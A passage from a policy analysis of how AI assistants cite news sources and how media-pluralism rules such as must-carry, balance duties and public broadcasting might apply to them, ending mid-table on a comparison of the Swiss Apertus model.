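The choice of assistant can determine whether a user sees a country's main news source. In late 2025 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news questions to four AI products. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the Guardian was a source for 58% of ChatGPT's answers and the BBC for none, although the BBC is Britain's most popular and trusted news outlet. Gemini did not use the BBC either, but Perplexity did in 36% of its answers and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, in 52.5%. ChatGPT also rarely cited Britain's largest right-leaning papers, using the Telegraph in 4% of answers, the Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in none.

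A hundred questions are enough to show a gap as large as the BBC's, but not to rank outlets with a few per cent each. IPPR's researchers also warned that the pattern can change overnight. Still, each of the four products relied heavily on its most-cited outlet. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, reports that this outlet received on average 34% of a product's links to journalism.

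The BBC is absent in large part because it tells AI companies' crawlers, the software that collects web pages, to stay away. In a reply to IPPR quoted in City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, OpenAI says it respects such choices. Perplexity cited the BBC despite the block. According to Tobitt, Perplexity says it works with other companies' crawlers and has changed its agreements with those companies so that the crawlers respect publishers' instructions.

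The effect of licensing is harder to establish. The Guardian has a paid agreement with OpenAI, which may help explain why ChatGPT used it more than any other outlet. But Google's Gemini also used the Guardian most, in 53% of its answers. The Guardian's website is free to read, which may matter as much as the licence. Researchers could separate the two effects by tracking an outlet's citations before and after it signs a deal.

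Concentration varies between companies too. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that 20 outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, compared with 31.9% for Google's and 28.5% for Perplexity's.

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) is the widest comparison, covering 77 countries. It compares how often five AI products cite news outlets with the web traffic those outlets receive. In the typical country, the HHI, a measure of concentration, was 1.23 times as high for citations as for traffic with Grok and 2.08 times as high with Gemini. The products' rankings of outlets were also more similar than the outlets' popularity would explain. For all five products, public service outlets' share of citations was smaller than their share of traffic in the typical country, though this result is based on 15 countries and questions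 in English.

Carragher also compared the effects of AI search and a merger on news concentration. Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery in October 2026 put CBS News and CNN under one owner, which raised the concentration of US news traffic by 9.9%. If all search traffic went through AI Overviews and followed its citations, concentration would rise by 33.3%. Readers follow few citations now, so the 33.3% figure describes a possible change in visibility, not a measured change in audiences. Still, it suggests that a regulator who reviews mergers but not AI citations could miss the larger effect.

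### What it could mean to carry a source

Suppose an assistant answers the tram question in three sentences with four links, and the law requires it to carry the local paper. On the weakest reading, the provider must keep the paper in the index it searches. This would cost little and would stop a provider from removing a critic altogether. But users cannot browse an assistant's index the way cable viewers can turn to any channel on the system. If the paper never ranks among the few pages that reach the model, its presence in the index makes no difference to the resident. A duty on providers also cannot bring in a publisher that has blocked them, as the BBC has.

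A citation quota modeled on the one-third rule would reserve one link in an answer with four, rounding down. Most cities' television stations would fit easily into 20 cable channels, but hundreds of news sites might compete for that one link. If 200 sites qualified and the assistant rotated among them, each would appear in one answer in 200, usually on a subject it had never covered. If the assistant chose the most relevant site instead, the choice would depend on the provider's own ranking, which the quota was supposed to restrain.

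Many questions also have no news source worth citing. Someone who wants to know when the public consultation on the tram closes needs the city's page. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that, among the 25 websites AI search engines cited most, government sites received 33% of the citations and Wikipedia 15.2%, while news outlets hardly appeared. This could mean that assistants neglect journalism, or only that most questions are not about news. Even in IPPR's test, which used only news questions, journalism made up 40% of the sources and government sites 23%. A quota for every answer would therefore need a rule about which questions it covers, and the provider would have to apply that rule millions of times a day.

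A regulator could instead apply the quota to a month's answers as a whole, requiring, for example, that a quarter of the citations on local affairs go to outlets that report locally. Rounding within a single answer would no longer matter, and no answer would need an irrelevant link to meet the quota. But a provider could meet it by citing local outlets for football results and road closures while leaving them out of every answer about a disputed tram line, so the regulator would have to check contested subjects separately.

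The law could instead require a link whenever an answer uses the paper's reporting, but links bring few readers, and a spoken answer has no link to click. Suppose 100,000 people ask about the tram, the paper always has one of the four links, and people click a link in 1% of answers, the rate Pew found for Google's summaries. That makes 1,000 clicks, and the paper would get 250 of them if they were split equally among the links.

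Naming the newspaper in the text of an answer would tell everyone who reads or hears it where the news came from. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026), a McGill University study, asked four assistants about 140 recent Canadian news articles. The assistants linked to a Canadian news site in 52% of their answers but named a Canadian source in the text of only 28%. When the assistants were asked for sources, the share of answers naming one rose to between 74% for Grok and 97% for Claude, so providers could make their assistants name sources far more often. But a named source is useful only if it supports the claim, and *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that chatbots' citation rates did not track their accuracy.

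Cable must-carry protects the programme itself, and only a duty to summarise the paper faithfully would protect its reporting in the same way. Space is again the first difficulty, because four sources sharing a typical 67-word Google summary equally would get about 17 words each, too few for the evidence and qualifications in a long investigation of the tram's costs.

Assistants also often get their sources wrong. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was seriously wrong in 31%, for instance because the answer credited an outlet with something it had not reported. Major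 errors of accuracy, such as invented details or outdated facts, appeared in 20%, and some answers had both problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing.

The broadcasters were judging products that compete with them for audiences, and providers have replaced their models since the tests in mid-2025. The BBC's own results had already improved since an earlier round, so current error rates may be much lower. Even if they are, a duty of faithful summary would be difficult to enforce. A regulator can check in a minute whether a cable system carries a channel, but to enforce this duty it would have to compare answers with articles and decide which omissions distort the reporting. It could realistically check only a sample of answers, and act against providers whose rate of misrepresentation stayed high.

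### The publisher's choice

A publisher's options look like the cable station's, but the guarantee is missing.

| What the outlet does | Cable station | Publisher and OpenAI | Publisher and Google in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Guaranteed carriage, unpaid | ChatGPT may use its pages, with no guarantee or payment | Google may use its pages, with no guarantee or payment |
| Refuses | Leaves the cable system | Drops out of ChatGPT's sources | Leaves AI answers but keeps its search ranking |
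| Bargains | Gets paid or leaves the system | Gets paid if OpenAI wants a deal | Gets paid if Google wants a deal |

Refusal is also a weaker threat against an assistant than against a cable operator. Cable subscribers who miss a cup final know what they have lost and whom to blame, but a resident doesn't notice that an answer about the tram leaves out one newspaper. The assistant may still get the facts elsewhere. Bridgman and Owen found that assistants covered 64% of paywalled articles and 70% of free ones, mostly because another outlet had published the same story. A publisher that withdraws may therefore lose its citation while its reporting stays in the answer. An exclusive investigation gives it more bargaining power, at least until other outlets repeat the findings.

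A duty to pay for news does not keep news in an assistant if the provider can stop using it. Canada's Online News Act made large platforms pay publishers but did not make them carry news, and Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there. Radsch and Schiffrin argue that a must-carry rule could have prevented the removal.

British publishers used to be unable to leave Google's AI Overviews without harming their position in ordinary search results. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), imposed on 3 June, lets them withhold their pages from Google's AI answers and AI training. Google may not demote them in its search results for doing so, in Britain or elsewhere. It must also explain how it uses their content, give them figures on how users engage with that content, and take reasonable steps to attribute it clearly and accurately.

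Most of these duties took effect on 3 December 2026. From that date, Google has to report clicks from AI Overviews by users in Britain, according to Dobler's (2026) *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen*. It has until March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from AI answers in search.

Limited space affected this rule too. Draft guidance referred to sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google objected that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources, and the CMA dropped the phrase. Under the final text, Google is to take account of user experience, design and source diversity when it attributes content. This competition rule therefore includes diversity, but only as one consideration among several, with no measure or minimum.

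The requirement does not oblige Google to cite or pay anyone. The CMA has said it will bring forward work on a fair exchange of value if necessary. *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) cites reports that Google has threatened to exclude publishers from its paid pilot deals if they leave AI Overviews. Turkey's competition board has gone further, according to *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). Its interim order of 8 October requires Google to let news publishers leave AI answers without losing visibility, not to discriminate among them, and to offer terms that reflect the economic value of their content. The announcement set no deadline or technical method.

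Unlike must-carry, which guarantees stations a place on cable, these rules let publishers withdraw, and the two aims can conflict. If several national papers withdraw, each may gain bargaining power, but users of AI Overviews will get answers based on fewer sources, as ChatGPT's users already do without the BBC. A rule closer to the cable model would let a publisher give up payment in return for a guarantee that assistants consult its pages on subjects it has covered. Large publishers would probably keep bargaining, but the guarantee would suit a local paper that no AI company is likely to offer a licence.

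### Who decides which sources count

Any such guarantee needs a list of outlets that qualify, and whoever writes the list gains opinion power. Cable law avoided this problem because stations already had licences and a location. Busch and Oster would require very large platforms to favour especially trustworthy sources, and their examples of trustworthy providers include public authorities, public broadcasters, quality journalism and research institutions. Public authorities are an odd choice for a pluralism rule because they can be parties to a dispute, as the city government is in the one over the tram line.

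Official lists are more dangerous where the government controls much of the media. Carragher found that for questions in a country's own language, 16.7% of the citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6% for questions in English. Russia and China accounted for most of the difference. A government with that much control over the media could use a prominence rule to raise the share. Democracies face a milder version of the risk. Radsch and Schiffrin report complaints that Canada's rules may entrench established broadcasters and marginalize newer media.

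One reply is to let outlets declare that they meet standards of editorial independence and accountability, as the European Media Freedom Act does. A very large platform must then warn a declared outlet before removing its content, and normally give it at least 24 hours to respond. No official has to approve the outlet first, but a dishonest outlet can make the same declaration, and the platform may reject a declaration it doubts. This protection against removal doesn't give the outlet a place in a ranking. It also doesn't apply to search engines, as Busch and Oster point out, so it doesn't cover ChatGPT search.

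Independent certification leaves more of the checking to outsiders. In the Journalism Trust Initiative, launched by Reporters Without Borders, auditors compare an outlet's procedures with a published standard on matters such as ownership and corrections. They do not rate individual articles or political views. The paperwork is easier for a national newspaper than for a local site with two reporters, so a rule that relied on certificates alone could exclude the outlets that most need help. Private certifiers can also come under political pressure. In November 2024, shortly before he became chairman of the FCC, Brendan Carr wrote to large technology companies challenging their use of ratings from NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites for reliability.

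A non-discrimination rule needs no list. The provider sets its own criteria for choosing sources and must apply them to every outlet. Germany's duty on search engines and social networks works roughly like this, and Britain added a fair ranking requirement for Google in June 2026. *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search* (Saran, 2026) describes the British requirement as a duty to rank ordinary results objectively. Such a rule could be used against a provider that demoted a critic or secretly favoured its licensing partners, but it wouldn't necessarily widen the range of sources. An assistant that always cited the most popular sites would treat every outlet alike and still leave out less popular ones, such as the local paper.

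Non-discrimination is the safest general duty because a mistaken regulator can do the least harm with it. Legislators who want to go further could borrow cable law's location test, which doesn't require the regulator to judge whether an outlet is trustworthy. For the tram question, the regulator would ask only whether an outlet has reporters in the city and has covered the tram. A partisan local site would pass, just as bad stations qualify for cable. Cable viewers can see which station they are watching, so to give its users the same information, an assistant would have to name the site whenever it used the site's reporting.

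## Balance duties and assistants that present several views

A regulator could set rules for an assistant's answers instead of deciding which sources it must carry. Broadcasting law takes this approach through balance duties, which require internal pluralism from each outlet. The United States, Britain and France have each enforced such a duty in a different way.

### How regulators enforced balance

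From 1949 to 1987 the FCC's fairness doctrine required American radio and television stations to cover controversial issues that mattered to their communities and to give contrasting views on those issues a reasonable hearing. The FCC acted on complaints. It could order a station to give an opponent free airtime and, in the worst case, refuse to renew the station's licence. The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in 1969.

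Hazlett and Sosa (1998), in *"Chilling" the Internet?*, argue that the fairness doctrine's two duties, to cover controversial issues and to present opposing views, worked against each other. The FCC let stations decide how to meet the first duty, so they could meet it with very little coverage. The second made every controversial programme a financial risk, because it could lead to legal bills and demands for free airtime. During a Californian referendum on bottle recycling, supporters of the measure wired 500 stations to demand that any station running the drinks industry's adverts give them twice as much airtime for free. Two thirds of the stations then refused the adverts. The FCC repealed the doctrine in August 1987. According to Pew Research Center, it had concluded that cable television had made channels less scarce and that the rule might be discouraging stations from covering important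 issues.

Informational programming on AM radio grew quickly after the FCC abolished the fairness doctrine in 1987. Hazlett and Sosa counted station formats in an industry yearbook and found that news, talk and public affairs rose from 4.29% of AM formats in 1975 to 27.60% in 1995. Of that increase, 20.89 percentage points came after 1987. The FCC had already dropped several other content rules for radio in 1981, with little effect on informational programming, so the end of the fairness doctrine is a more likely cause.

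But the doctrine ended for FM stations on the same day, and the informational share there rose only from 4.64% to 7.39% over the twenty years. Hazlett and Sosa attribute the difference to AM's poorer sound, which matters less for speech than for music, so AM had more to gain from talk once the rule was gone. But AM stations were losing music listeners to FM anyway, and nationally syndicated talk shows were a cheap replacement. Repeal probably helped talk radio grow, but the figures cannot show by how much.

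Counts of radio stations by format also do not measure the range of opinions broadcast. A station with one conservative host all day counts the same as a station that holds debates, and conservative hosts came to dominate talk radio. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a balance duty can reduce the amount of political discussion, but it does not show that listeners heard a wider range of views without one.

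Britain still has a balance duty, called due impartiality, which the regulator Ofcom enforces under the Communications Act 2003. "Due" means appropriate to the subject and the type of programme, so broadcasters need not give each side equal time or include every argument. On major political controversies, they must include a wide range of significant views and give each due weight, in one programme or across a linked series. In 2024 Ofcom decided to fine the channel GB News £100,000 for an hour-long programme in which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, answered an audience's questions almost unchallenged. GB News took the decision to court.

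France used to judge broadcasters' balance mainly by counting politicians' airtime. The campaign group Reporters Without Borders complained that CNews, a news channel in the billionaire Vincent Bolloré's media group, gave too narrow a range of opinion, and the regulator, Arcom, declined to act. On 13 February 2024 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that Arcom also had to consider the views of presenters, commentators and guests. The court gave Arcom six months to reconsider the complaint, and did not itself decide whether CNews had broken the law.

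Arcom then adopted a test of "manifest and persistent imbalance", which it applies to at least a month of a news channel's output. Arcom's *Plurality of thought and opinion* (2026) describes how it used the test on CNews. Staff examined 168 hours of the channel's most watched programmes from March 2025, noting which views people expressed on each topic and how much room opponents got. Arcom found that one interpretation of the news predominated, centred on the threat that immigration and Islam allegedly pose to France. It also found that presenters often steered debates, while dissenters got less time or were quickly dismissed. In June 2026 it served CNews with a formal notice, which carries no penalty but allows sanctions if the channel breaks the rule again. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the notice requires balance across the schedule, not in every programme.

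Arcom issued a second notice in July over a report and a debate during the municipal elections that it judged too favourable to Rachida Dati. RTL's *Aucune intention de fermer CNews* (2026) quotes Arcom's president as denying any wish to close the channel. CNews argues that the June notice infringes its editorial freedom. *Pétition contre CNews* (Merle, 2026) reports that members of parliament have shelved a petition for the channel's removal, which had more than a million signatures, and that the legal dispute was still before the Conseil d'État in mid-November.

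French and British regulators can judge balance over a series or a month because the same audience may watch several programmes. But a resident who gets a one-sided answer about the tram line from an assistant gains nothing if a stranger gets the opposite answer, so a balance duty for assistants would have to apply to single answers or conversations. Arcom's sampling method would still help distinguish a persistent pattern from an occasional bad answer. Its process would be too slow, though, because the June notice came fifteen months after the broadcasts, and a provider would probably have replaced the model by then.

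### One question and three kinds of pluralism

An assistant's answer can also be balanced in different ways. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three forms of pluralism for language models. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable views, a steerable model follows the view the user chooses, and a distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a given population would.

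Suppose a survey finds that 55% of residents want the tram line, 25% oppose it because of the cost, 15% would rather have more buses, and 5% object because the route crosses a park. The table shows the answer a resident who asks about the tram would get under each form.

| Form | Answer to the resident | Closest equivalent in media |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | All four positions, with the main reasons for each | A broadcast discussion under due impartiality |
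| Steerable | The best case for whichever position the resident asks for | A newsstand |
| Distributional | One position, chosen so that 55 answers in 100 favour the tram, 25 object to the cost, and so on | Airtime in proportion to public support |

The Overton answer suits a resident who has not decided, but giving four positions with reasons may take several hundred words, and a shorter version can reduce the park to a single clause. The Overton answer also does not settle how much space each view deserves. British law handles that question with "due weight" and a regulator's judgement.

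Letting users steer an assistant toward one view is useful when, for example, a shopkeeper on a tram route wants help writing a letter against the tram. An assistant that insisted on adding the case for the tram would be a nuisance. The danger is that an assistant may guess a view the user never stated and supply arguments for it unasked.

Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey, but as a rule for answers it gives each user only one side, as described earlier. Only one resident in 20 would get the case about the park. In July 2025 France's Conseil d'État rejected a similar rule for broadcasting. Four organisations wanted nine television channels and five radio stations to give each current of opinion speaking time in proportion to its weight in French society. The court's *Pluralism in television and radio* explains that Arcom, the regulator, had no power to require this,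 because it would have had to assign speakers to political camps and ration their time. Arcom must instead assess diversity as a whole.

A sensible duty would therefore require assistants to present the range of views by default, and a single view when the user clearly asks for one.

### How developers test for political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic published tests in late 2025, each of which fits a different form of pluralism. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, drawn from US party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic has five questions, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The immigration questions, for instance, include a complaint about "racist border militarization" and another about an invasion.

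OpenAI used GPT-5 thinking, one of its own models, to grade the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The grader looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view with charged language
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another when several views are legitimate
- refusing to answer without good reason

GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. The earlier models scored 0.107 and 0.138 at worst, so the improvement is a few hundredths of a point. Neutral questions produced little bias, emotionally charged ones produced more, and charged liberal ones produced the most.

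OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show any sign of political bias. Most questions have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is a poor measure of bias in political answers. Even at that rate, a billion answers could include nearly 100,000 biased ones. The test also excluded web search, so an assistant could score perfectly and still omit the local paper's investigation of the tram.

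According to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, Anthropic compared answers to 1,350 pairs of requests taking opposite sides on 150 political topics. The main score, even-handedness, is lower if a model writes three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Separate scores measure how often answers acknowledge opposing views and how often the model refuses.

In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) gives 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4, and notes that Anthropic accepts there is no agreed definition of political bias. The graders were Claude models, so it counts in the test's favour that two competitors scored highest, but gaps of a point or two mean very little. When Anthropic repeated part of the test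 with GPT-5 as the grader, the Claude and GPT-5 graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes this partly to GPT-5 giving credit for polite, neutral replies that did not do what the user had asked.

A high even-handedness score shows that a model can be steered equally well to either side, not that any one answer contains several views. On Anthropic's own figures, Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 28% of its answers and Opus 4.1 in 46%. Many of the requests were for one-sided essays, where the user may want the other side left out. Still, a regulator who read only the headline score could easily take it as evidence that individual answers present a range of views.

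Both companies were right to count refusals. Under the fairness doctrine, a station's safest choice was often to say nothing about controversial issues. A provider that fears complaints can likewise have its assistant refuse to discuss them, and a test that ignored refusals would reward this.

The user ratings and the Washington Post test described earlier were less favorable to OpenAI's models, and Americans also rated Grok as clearly left-leaning despite its high score in Anthropic's evaluation. These results can all be accurate, because a model may write equally good essays for both parties on request and still lean one way when asked what the country should do. A regulator would need to test both situations, with questions the companies had not seen.

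### Training models to give broader answers

Developers can directly train models to present more views. The small Qwen model described earlier covered nearly three times as much of a list of views after a scoring program rewarded its broader answers. An even smaller version, with 1.5 billion parameters, increased its coverage from 19.5% to 43.9%. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* explains that the program pairs each view in the answer with at most one view on the list, so a vague sentence about "community concerns" cannot count as three separate objections to the tram.

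The gains were smaller for longer lists. The 3-billion-parameter model covered 54.6% of the views on lists of five, but 42.3% on lists of ten. It did better than an older method in which one model summarises answers from several others, each trained on a different community's texts. A machine generated the lists, and people then reviewed them. A model trained this way learns the range of views on the list, including any omissions.

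Other methods address the remaining two forms. Sorensen and colleagues' *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) trains models on more than 40 datasets in which many different answers are valid, such as survey responses. These models were often better than ordinary assistants at answering as a described group would, or at matching the spread of answers in a population.

*Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry et al., 2025) leaves the model unchanged and has several copies of it discuss a question in different roles, which can be drawn from a national election survey. Another copy can then summarise the discussion. In three experiments, people from the intended audience preferred text from these simulated focus groups to the model's ordinary output in 75% of trials. The experiments measured whether a text appealed to a particular group, such as liberals or conservatives, which is closer to steering a model towards one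 audience than to presenting a breadth of views. Each answer also takes several runs of the model, which would multiply computing costs for a provider with hundreds of millions of users.

### Neutrality as a condition of federal contracts

The US government already requires the language models its agencies buy to be neutral. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, of 23 July 2025, sets two principles for these models. They must be truthful when users want facts or analysis, and they must be neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can make such judgements visible enough to comply by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt.

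The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to change their purchasing rules. Agencies must write the two principles into contracts and obtain basic documents from suppliers, including a description of the model, as well as a way for users to report bad answers. A supplier that breaks the terms and does not fix the breach can lose the contract and have to pay to remove the model.

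Critics usually object that a government that defines neutrality can impose its own views, and the order gives some grounds for this. The only dogma it names is one that the president's opponents tend to support. Its preamble treats the idea of systemic racism as part of that dogma, although Americans disagree about it in good faith. An assistant that presented both sides of that argument would have Overton pluralism, but its supplier might reasonably worry about losing the contract.

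Selective enforcement is a related risk. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded explanations from four AI companies after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. In August the advocacy group Public Citizen and its allies urged the budget office to keep Grok out of government because of its antisemitic posts and its owner's interventions. A month later the government's purchasing agency offered Grok to every federal department for 42 cents. The offer did not clearly breach the rules, since the detailed guidance did not yet exist, but it does not suggest a strict reading of neutrality.

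The fairness doctrine shows how officials can abuse such a power. Both parties did so, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Hazlett and Sosa recount that Democrats under Kennedy and Johnson monitored right-wing radio and sent stations 1,035 letters, which won 1,678 hours of free airtime. A Kennedy official later said the aim was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they gave up. Nixon's aides threatened the television networks with complaints, and his allies challenged the licences of the Washington Post's Florida stations, which kept them at considerable expense.

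The order's defenders can reply that a buyer may specify what it wants, and that the order covers only the government's own purchases. But a company that sells one model to everyone may find it cheapest to train that model to suit its most demanding customer. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its neutrality as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* linked training that rewards references to traditional values and institutions to political pressure. The timing is consistent with that reading but doesn't prove it, because a company with customers in both parties has commercial reasons to be even-handed anyway.

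Disclosure is the least dangerous part of the order because it lets outsiders judge a model's slant without an official having to define neutrality. If a country wants an official standard, the French arrangement is safer than a contract clause, because a supplier that quietly adjusts its model to keep a contract leaves nothing for a court to review. In France, Arcom has to publish its findings, and a channel can challenge them before a court that has already corrected Arcom once.

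### Where the range of reasonable views ends

No answer can include every opinion, so someone has to decide which to leave out. In 2018 Ofcom found that BBC radio had broken broadcasting rules because a presenter had not sufficiently challenged the former chancellor Nigel Lawson's false claims about the climate. A balance duty does not require a broadcaster to treat a well-established fact as one side of a debate, and an assistant should not have to either.

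The boundary is harder to find when views are changing. The training method for Overton pluralism follows what society accepts at the time, so an assistant in 1900 might have left votes for women out of many answers. A model that learned its list of views this year will also tend to repeat it next year, when opinion has changed. Acceptability is therefore a worse test for a legal duty than the one described earlier, which uses evidence for questions of fact and public support for questions of value.

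An assistant that waits for official confirmation can leave out new evidence when it matters most to a decision. Before the local paper published its investigation, the claim that the tram would cost twice the official estimate might have looked like a rumour. Once the investigation was out, an assistant could include the claim, name the paper and add that the city disputes the figure, so that the resident could judge it. British broadcasters handle disputed claims in much the same way, and this requires less of the provider than deciding whether the claim is true.

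Steering also reduces the harm from drawing the line in the wrong place. If the default answer leaves out the case for making the whole city car-free, a resident can still ask for it. But only people who already know the view exists can do that, so steering cannot replace a broad default.

### Balanced answers and a varied market

Even a well-chosen range of viewpoints can reduce variety across the market if every assistant presents the same one. Suppose a balance duty raised every model's coverage from 39%, the average in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' tests, to 60%, but with the same viewpoints in each. Someone who uses one assistant would see more viewpoints than before, but someone who consulted all eight models would see only 60%, down from the 69% they used to cover between them. Viewpoints that only one or two models had covered could disappear from the market.

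This trade-off would be good for most people, because few compare several assistants on the same question. But it would disadvantage minority views and weaken the market's ability to correct itself. The harm would probably be greater if companies trained their models against one official test, since every assistant would then have the same gaps as the test.

CNews's defenders similarly argue that the channel adds variety to French media, which they regard as left-leaning (Brussels Signal, *Conservative news channel CNews targeted by Arcom again*, 2026). French law accepts this reasoning for newspapers. A witness at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, used the image of a newsstand, where readers choose among titles that need not be balanced themselves. Broadcasting is different because it has room for fewer outlets. CNews is one of only four national 24-hour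 news channels, so a one-sided channel takes up a quarter of the places.

Anyone can start an AI assistant, as with a newspaper, but a few assistants have most of the users, as in broadcasting. That suggests a balance duty that depends on size. An assistant with more than, say, 30% of use, the German threshold for television, would have to show a range of views by default. A small assistant run by a church or a party could argue for its own position as long as it told users so. The duty would cover ChatGPT but not Gab's Arya. The regulator could require large assistants to show a minimum breadth of views without listing which ones, and could change its test questions every year.

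This would leave room for voices that a balanced assistant misses. Two large assistants might each set out all four positions on the tram and still rely on the city's cost estimate. Opponents of the tram who ran a small assistant would have a much stronger reason to have it search for the local paper's figures and put them first.

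## Public broadcasting as a model for public assistants

Carriage rules and balance duties are meant to change how private companies behave. Public broadcasting instead adds a supplier that doesn't depend on a private owner or on advertisers. A government could do the same for assistants by funding an assistant or the model that one runs on.

### What makes a broadcaster public

A channel needs more than public money to be a public broadcaster. It has a duty of universal service, so it has to reach mountain villages that would never repay the cost of a transmitter and language groups too small to interest advertisers. A law or charter sets its remit, such as news, education and regional programmes. Its funding comes from a licence fee or a budget fixed for several years, so ministers can't stop paying for a programme they dislike. A board separates the editors from the government.

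A channel without the last two is a state broadcaster, even if it is called a public one. In *Manole and others v. Moldova* (2009), a case on internal pluralism that Brogi and Albanesi cite, the European Court of Human Rights found that Moldova had violated freedom of expression because its law did not protect the national broadcaster's management from government control. Independence is usually a matter of degree. British ministers have a large say in the BBC's licence fee and choice of chair, but they don't choose its news stories.

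Public broadcasting seems to leave people better informed. *Media System, Public Knowledge and Democracy* (Curran et al., 2009) surveyed about 1,000 people in each of four countries. In the United States, where public television has a small audience, 62% could not identify the Kyoto Accords as a treaty on climate change, compared with 39% in Britain and 20% in Denmark and Finland. On serious news, the most educated Americans scored about 40 percentage points higher than the least educated. The gap in Britain was about 14 points, as one would hope with a broadcaster that has a duty to serve everyone. But these countries also differ in their schools, size and politics, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from television.

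Stuart Soroka and colleagues' *Auntie Knows Best?* (2013) is better evidence because it compares people within the same country. Using surveys from six countries, the researchers matched people who watched public news with similar people who watched commercial news. Overall, those who watched public news knew more about current affairs. The difference varied between broadcasters and tended to be larger where the broadcaster had more legal independence, a higher proportion of public funding and a larger audience. Six countries are too few to separate the effects of these conditions, and viewers of public news may already have been more curious in ways the surveys missed. Still, the results give no reason to expect much from a public assistant that the government controls or that hardly anyone uses.

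### A broadcaster's own assistant

In March 2025 the public broadcaster Swedish Radio added a news chatbot to its app. The chatbot runs on Neo, a system built by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). According to the EBU's *Ask away* (2025), the chatbot's answers come only from Swedish Radio's journalism, going back to October 2020.

Neo first checks whether a question is about news and whether it refers to a particular period. It then searches the archive by keyword and by meaning, grades the articles it finds, and passes the best ones to a language model, which writes an answer with links. Neo has no language model of its own. It switches between several existing models depending on the task, according to JournalismAI's *Beyond blue links*. The broadcaster therefore controls the retrieval and the instructions, while other organisations control the base model and most of the fine-tuning.

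Building on existing models keeps costs down. Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, spent A$2.7 million over two financial years on a chatbot called ABC Assist, according to Capital Brief. That is far less than it costs to train a large model. Even so, the ABC later made deep staff cuts in the unit that had described the tool as a "knowledge navigator".

Public broadcasters' chatbots have had modest use. Noir (2025), in *EBU Neo*, reports close to 10,000 queries in one month to Swedish Radio's version of the Neo chatbot, or about one for every thousand Swedes. Users gave half of the answers four or five stars out of five, though Noir helps to run the project and the people who rate answers may not be typical. SwissInfo and Latvia's LSM have also put versions of Neo on their websites. A separate project, ChatEurope, answers questions about European affairs. DW Innovation's *ChatEurope*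 reports that the tool under-delivered at first but has since become much better.

A broadcaster's assistant can also answer only from what the broadcaster has reported. If no reporter has covered the tram line, the resident gets no answer, whereas ChatGPT would at least find the city's project page. Noir sees some value in these failures, because editors can learn from them what the public wants to know and can't find. He also suggests that broadcasters could share archives, so a Swede who asks about Oktoberfest gets an answer from German reporting.

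### Public models that others can build on

Switzerland has gone further and trained its own model. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025 and version 1.5 in July 2026. It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Anyone can download and adapt it, and the developers publish the training data and code. According to *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the training data excludes pages whose owners refuse AI crawlers, even if those pages appear in an older web collection.

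EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* describes initial support of more than 10 million hours of chip time, along with 20 million Swiss francs from the public body that funds both universities. That money covers a whole research programme, so Apertus itself cost less. SATW's *Compliant by design* reports that training took several months on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips and used over a million francs' worth of electricity.

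The best available comparison of Apertus with commercial models comes from Liip (2026), a Zurich agency that runs a chatbot for questions about the city. Liip ran Apertus and OpenAI's models on the same platform, including GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. It scored the answers automatically and counted those above 3 out of 6 as good.

| Liip's measure | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Luna |
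|---|---|---|---|---|
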